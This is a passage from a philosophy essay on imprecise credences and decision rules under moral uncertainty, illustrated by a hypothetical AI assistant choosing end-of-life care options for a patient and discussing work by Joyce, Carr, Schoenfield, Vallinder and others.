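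Jon Williamson, who favours the most evenly spread distribution that the evidence allows, accepts that this distribution depends on the language used to describe the problem. But he replies that the choice of language itself encodes some of our evidence. This is plausible in an established science, where researchers have kept the terms that proved useful, but less so for the patient's family, who may be arguing about "comfort" and "length of life" only because a doctor introduced those words.

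The counting problem is a good objection to flat priors, but it supports only a very wide set. Suppose the assistant had reached its range of 0.3 to 0.7 by giving every hypothesis a probability of at least 0.3. Once it divides V2 into two versions, their combined probability is at least 0.6, so V1 can have at most 0.4. On the new range of 0.3 to 0.4, the hospital is worth at least 6 and home care at most 4. So a bounded set, like a flat prior, can depend on how we divide the hypotheses. The vacuous set avoids this problem because it puts no limits on V1's probability.

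Another reply is to accept that no reason favours any prior and to adopt one anyway. William James argued that people are free to believe what they like as long as it is consistent with their evidence, and subjective Bayesians such as Bruno de Finetti held a similar view. This may satisfy a person making choices about their own life, but an assistant needs more justification for sending someone else to hospital because its prior happened to be 0.3.

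### Even odds from knowledge and from ignorance

Defenders of sets often compare two coins. In the version in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017), you know that one coin is fair, but all you know about the other is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Someone with precise credences will probably have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both. James Joyce thinks this is wrong for the second coin, because the person acts as if they had a reason to exclude chances other than 0.5. He thinks their set should include every credence from 0.05 to 0.95.

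Franz Huber's work suggests a way to measure the difference. The degree to which the evidence has no bearing on a claim is 1 minus the sum of the lowest probability of the claim and the lowest probability of its negation. For the assistant's range of 0.3 to 0.7, this is 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4. It is 1 for a vacuous credence and 0 for every precise one, so on this measure someone with precise credences always treats the evidence as bearing fully on the claim.

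The usual reply is that precise credences show the difference in how much they change with new evidence. Someone who has watched a hundred tosses will hardly change their credence after one more, but someone who has seen none will change it a lot. Brian Skyrms calls this stability *resilience*. This works for coins, but resilience can't show how well supported the assistant's credence in V1 is. If no available evidence distinguishes V1 from V2, a credence of 0.5 in V1 is perfectly resilient, however little supports it. An assistant with a single prior would hold that credence as firmly as its credence of 0.5 in heads for a coin it knows is fair.

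This is one of the better reasons for a set, because the feature that makes the uncertainty unresolvable also removes the standard way of marking ignorance with a single number. But in the coin cases, we know which set to use because it contains the credences that might equal the coin's objective chance. Claims such as V1 don't seem to have chances of that kind. If V1 is a basic truth about what is good, no random process made it true, so its chance is presumably 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Joyce's method would then give only the two extreme credences, or a vacuous credence if we fill in the values between them. A defender of the range from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore needs another basis for those bounds.

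### Uncertainty about what to believe

*Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) most directly challenges the link between thin evidence and imprecise belief. Carr discusses an example of Elga's in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste from a bag. No exact number seems right for how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, so defenders of sets prescribe an interval, perhaps 0.2 to 0.8. Carr replies that these bounds are arbitrary, because nothing favours that interval over one that ends at 0.80001.

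A defender could say that both intervals are acceptable. Carr answers that someone with a precise credence can say the same about 0.4 and 0.5. Anyone who allows an arbitrary choice between intervals still has to explain why an arbitrary choice between numbers is wrong. In a related step of the argument, some philosophers infer that when several attitudes to a claim seem reasonable, only the broad attitude containing all of them is permitted. Castro and Hart (2019) reject this inference in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*. If 0.3 and 0.7 both seem acceptable, that is, on its face, a reason to permit either.

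Carr's alternative is to keep credences precise and be uncertain about which credences one ought to have. The assistant could have a credence of 0.5 in V1 while doubting that its evidence supports 0.5 any better than 0.3. It could tell the family about this doubt as honestly as an assistant with a set could. If there is no fact about which credence the evidence supports, Carr holds that what rationality requires is indeterminate, but that this never makes a precise credence impermissible.

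This second point is the important one for V1. If the assistant is certain that its evidence favours no particular number, it has no uncertainty about what the evidence favours. Carr's position is then that the assistant may use a precise credence, which is compatible with permitting a set but not with requiring one.

Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, gives a different reason for permitting sets. She separates what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe, which depends partly on that person's cognitive capacities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her view is that the evidence always supports a precise credence, but people who cannot work it out need not have one. This would permit a nurse faced with a thick medical file to have an imprecise credence. It does not explain why an assistant with unlimited computing power should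 have one in V1, because the difficulty there is not computational.

### Probabilities over priors

Someone reluctant to choose one prior might instead assign probabilities to several. For a single choice, this is equivalent to using one prior, because the weighted priors average to one number. For example, equal weights on 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.5.

In the care example, the extra detail does not affect learning either. When the rater who is right 80% of the time says comfort, the weights on the two priors move to 0.38 and 0.62, because the prior that favoured comfort made her answer more likely. The two priors become about 0.63 and 0.90. Their weighted average is 0.8, the same value a plain credence of 0.5 would have reached.

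The weights could matter if the assistant used them in another way, such as following the prior with the most weight or ignoring priors with very little. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule that used the weights to leave some options unranked would depart from standard Bayesian theory as much as a credal set does. Williamson sees this as a reason to stop at a single distribution, because anyone who moves up to a set must explain why they shouldn't move up again to a set of sets. The Encyclopedia answers that a model of belief needs only as much complexity as its purpose requires, just as a model of the tides must include the moon but can leave out Venus.

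On Sarah Moss's account, you can have an imprecise credence and still act on a precise one. In one of her examples, you have to decide whether your elderly mother would be happier living with you or with your sister in another city. You have no settled view, but each time a decision depends on the question, you have to identify with one of the precise credences in your range and act on it. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, interprets identifying with a credence as *accepting* a claim about probability, which means treating the claim as true when making a decision without necessarily believing it. The assistant could accept that V1 has a probability of 0.5 while arranging this patient's care, and still have no precise credence in V1.

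If Moss and Lennertz are right, a single prior still determines the choice, and the set only keeps the assistant from mistaking a working assumption for a belief. That could matter in practice, because the assistant could tell the family that it had made the assumption, and could change the assumption without new evidence if they objected.

### Are sets more accurate?

Some philosophers think accuracy is the only aim of belief, and that every rule about belief should follow from that aim. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. On a common measure, the Brier score, a credence c scores 1 − (1 − c)² if the claim is true and 1 − c² if it is false. A credence of 0.7 in V1 therefore scores 0.91 if V1 is true and 0.51 if it isn't.

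The Brier score is *strictly proper*, so anyone with a precise credence expects it to score higher than any alternative. An assistant with a credence of 0.7 expects to score 0.79 and expects a credence of 0.3 to score only 0.63. An assistant with a credence of 0.3 expects the reverse. The assistant therefore cannot use accuracy to decide which prior to choose.

They also seem unable to recommend a set. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no numerical score for imprecise credences is strictly proper. Schoenfield's 2017 article has a simpler argument for a similar conclusion. It assumes that a score runs from 0 to 1, that it behaves sensibly for precise credences, and that no coherent state of belief scores at least as well as another in every possible case and better in at least one. The assistant's range of 0.3 to 0.7 can illustrate the reasoning.

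1. Some measure gives the range a score if V1 is true. Say it is 0.75.
2. Scores for precise credences vary continuously from 0 to 1, so some precise credence also scores 0.75 if V1 is true. On the Brier score, it is 0.5.
3. If V1 is false, the credence of 0.5 scores 0.75 again. If the range scored more than that, it would never do worse than 0.5 and would sometimes do better. If it scored less, the same would hold in reverse. The assumptions exclude both.
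4. The range therefore scores 0.75 if V1 is false, exactly as the precise credence does.

A different score in the first step would lead to a different precise credence, but some precise credence always matches the range in both cases. Schoenfield concludes that an interest in accuracy can never require someone to have an imprecise credence about a coin. She argues that this holds even if the scores are not numbers. She also argues that philosophers who think both that accuracy is the only aim of belief and that people should match their credences to known chances cannot even permit sets when evidence is incomplete.

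Joyce defends both accuracy as the aim of belief and imprecise credences. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that he cannot keep both in their usual form. Joyce would give up the assumption that a number can measure accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler propose a condition weaker than strict propriety, which numerical scores for sets can satisfy. Jason Konek also has an account on which accuracy supports imprecise credences in some cases. Carr's earlier article *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that such results hold only for some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule.

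Ben Levinstein gives another reply in *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences*, arguing that the objections fail if an imprecise credence is indeterminate, so that there is no fact about which precise credence the person has. He adds that people can value truth in different ways, for example by caring more about believing truths or about avoiding errors, and that someone whose values of this kind are unsettled may end up with unsettled credences.

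Unless one of these proposals succeeds, the assistant cannot defend its set as a way of getting closer to the truth about V1. It can still say that the set reflects its evidence, but it would need to explain why beliefs should reflect evidence in this way if that does not make them more accurate.

### Do moral claims have probabilities?

So far we have treated V1 like a claim about a coin. Vallinder finds that most of the standard arguments for representing beliefs with probabilities also work for moral claims, assuming that those claims are true or false.

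One argument is that people whose betting prices break the laws of probability are open to sure losses from a Dutch book. This argument can still apply to V1, even though nobody can settle a bet on what is good. Nobody could settle a bet on how fast the universe will be expanding after all intelligent life has died, yet we expect credences about that to obey the laws of probability. We can also imagine that God will announce what is good, which would settle the bet.

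A subtler difficulty is that basic moral truths, if there are any, may be necessarily true. Anyone who bets against one is then bound to lose, so the argument would seem to require certainty about ethics. Vallinder avoids this by using Mahtani's idea that a loss counts as "sure" only if the bets would lose money however we interpreted their non-logical words, such as "good". A similar change avoids the same difficulty for the argument that credences should obey the laws of probability because those that don't are needlessly inaccurate.

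The argument from preferences is weaker. It proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of rationality acts as if they were maximising expected value with definite probabilities. To apply this to moral views, we must be able to compare differences in value between any two views. Vallinder doubts that we always can. Kant ranked murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help a stranger, but it makes little sense to ask which gap is larger on his view.

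Another argument starts from judgments about which of two claims is more likely. To have a single probability distribution, a person must be able to compare every pair of claims in this way, and Vallinder thinks imprecision in these judgments may be more common in ethics. Physicists know Planck's constant to at least ten significant figures, but if utility and equality are both valuable, nobody is likely to find the rate of exchange between them nearly as precisely. Many comparisons may therefore have no rational answer.

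If we require only that a person's comparisons could be extended to a complete and consistent list, a theorem of the philosopher Richard Bradley gives a set of distributions. One claim then counts as at least as likely as another exactly when it is at least as likely under every distribution in the set. For example, the assistant might judge V1 at least as likely as two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and no more likely than at least one head. Its credence in V1 would then run from 0.25 to 0.75. Such comparisons are a more natural source of bounds than objective chances, but we would still have to explain why the assistant made those comparisons and not slightly different ones.

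Vallinder's conclusion is weaker than the one we began with. He treats a set of priors as the general case but allows the set to have only one member, so precise credences remain permissible. He prefers this to requiring more than one member because having to include every prior compatible with the evidence leads to belief inertia about almost everything.

### Uncertainty about the rule

William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue that someone unsure which moral view is right should choose the option with the highest expected moral value. They assume precise credences and remark in passing that their view could be restated with imprecise ones. Restating it would take some work, because an option would then have a range of expected values, and different rules for comparing these ranges can rank the options differently.

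van Capelleveen (2022), in *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, examines what a person should do if they are rationally unsure which of those rules to follow. One candidate, which Rinard proposed, permits an option if it is best on every distribution in the set, forbids it if it is best on none, and otherwise leaves its status indeterminate. In the care example, the rule forbids C and the poorer form of home care (D), and leaves it indeterminate whether A and B are permissible. An assistant might find this rule, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin all plausible.

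An agent unsure which decision rule to use could follow the one it finds most plausible, or weigh the rules in some other way. But van Capelleveen argues that each of these second-order principles, once it can handle imprecise credences, is a variation on one of the rules already in dispute. It would be strange for the agent to consider its doubts about the original rules but ignore its doubts about the variations.

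The alternative is to add a third-order principle for choosing among the second-order ones, then a fourth-order one, and so on without end. Van Capelleveen describes a case in which the principles disagree at every level, so no option is ever deemed permissible, even though every principle the person takes seriously implies that some option always is. He concludes that uncertainty about the rules should not affect the choice, and that people should follow the correct rule even if it is unclear what that rule is.

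This result is awkward for supporters of sets, because their argument against adopting a single prior seems to apply equally to adopting a single decision rule. No observation favours E-admissibility over Γ-maximin, yet the rule the assistant adopts will determine whether it chooses A, B or C. If it may act on one rule anyway, it is hard to see why it may not act on one prior. A supporter can answer that we can compare rules by their consequences, as Levi did when he rejected maximality, but have no similar argument for 0.5 over 0.4. This answer has some merit, but those arguments have not produced agreement, and an assistant has to act before they do.

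### Which representation suits which kind of uncertainty

Unresolvable uncertainty about value may have any of four sources, which call for different treatment, but the argument for a set does not distinguish between them.

When a person's behaviour fits many values, there is still a fact about what she wants, even though the observer cannot see it. Probabilities therefore make sense here, and leaving them out can permit bad choices. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, behaviour alone never excludes the exact reverse of a person's values. If the assistant's reward set contains V1 and its reverse, on which comfort is bad, all four options are permissible, including D, which is one point worse than A for anyone who values comfort. A credal set excludes D if every member gives V1 a higher probability than its reverse. Since people rarely seek out discomfort, that is a safe assumption, although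 the patient's behaviour alone cannot establish it. So a set of priors suits this case. It should be as narrow as general knowledge about people allows, and if that knowledge is good enough, a single prior will do.

Disagreement between people calls for a different sort of set. Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler argue that when equally well-informed people disagree, an imprecise credence is the right way to resolve the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports work by Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana showing that imprecise ways of combining opinions have attractive features that precise ones lack. A set that contains the daughter's view and the son's preserves whatever they agree on, but it leaves out how many people hold each view. If 999 raters favour comfort and one favours length of life, the set has the same two extremes as it would if they were evenly divided. Developers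 who want the number of people holding each view to matter must weight the raters' views. Those weights measure how much influence each view should have, not the probability that it is true.

The case is different when a patient cannot compare two kinds of care, because there may be nothing for her to find out. A set of utility functions without probabilities describes her better than any credence, since a small improvement to one option, such as the friend's daily visit, does not settle her choice. The assistant may still be unsure which utility functions belong in her set, and it can represent that uncertainty with ordinary probabilities, as Benavoli and colleagues proposed.

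Developers face the same choice when the objectives of an AI system conflict. Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), starts from proofs in population ethics that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy every one of several compelling principles. He argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should therefore have uncertain objectives. He compares representing this uncertainty with a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, and with a probability distribution over complete orderings. He shows that in both cases the impossibility proofs become theorems about uncertainty, which give a minimum amount of uncertainty that any such system must have.

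Suppose three firm intuitions rank X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. A partial ordering that contradicts none of them can include only one, because any two together imply the opposite of the third. A probability distribution can give some weight to all three. If it divides its probability equally between the three complete orderings that each violate one intuition, every intuition has a probability of 2/3. The distribution keeps more of the original intuitions, but it also implies that one complete ordering is the right one. A partial ordering suits outcomes that really are incomparable because it doesn't imply this.

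Finally, some questions about value may have no correct answer, in which case the dispute about accuracy no longer applies. Philosophers disagree about whether these questions call for a set, though they may seem to be the clearest case for one. Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, describes Robert Williams's view that there is no rule about what attitude to take to an indeterminate claim. Bowen accepts that there is no unique correct attitude, but argues that the laws of probability still limit the options. On this view, a set of credences can represent a person's definite attitude to an indeterminate claim, and a set of such sets can represent an attitude that is itself indeterminate. Williamson feared that the argument would lead to this extra level, which Bowen permits but does not require.

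The assistant may not know which of these cases it is in, since philosophers disagree about whether hard choices involve ignorance, vagueness or incomparable goods. This often makes no difference to the choice between A, B and C, because E-admissibility permits the same options whether the weights on V1 and V2 are degrees of belief or, as in Levi's account, acceptable compromises. The interpretation matters when someone wants to narrow the set. If the weights are degrees of belief, the assistant needs grounds for thinking one hypothesis more probable. If they are compromises, the patient can narrow the set herself by deciding how much comfort she is willing to give up for another month of life.
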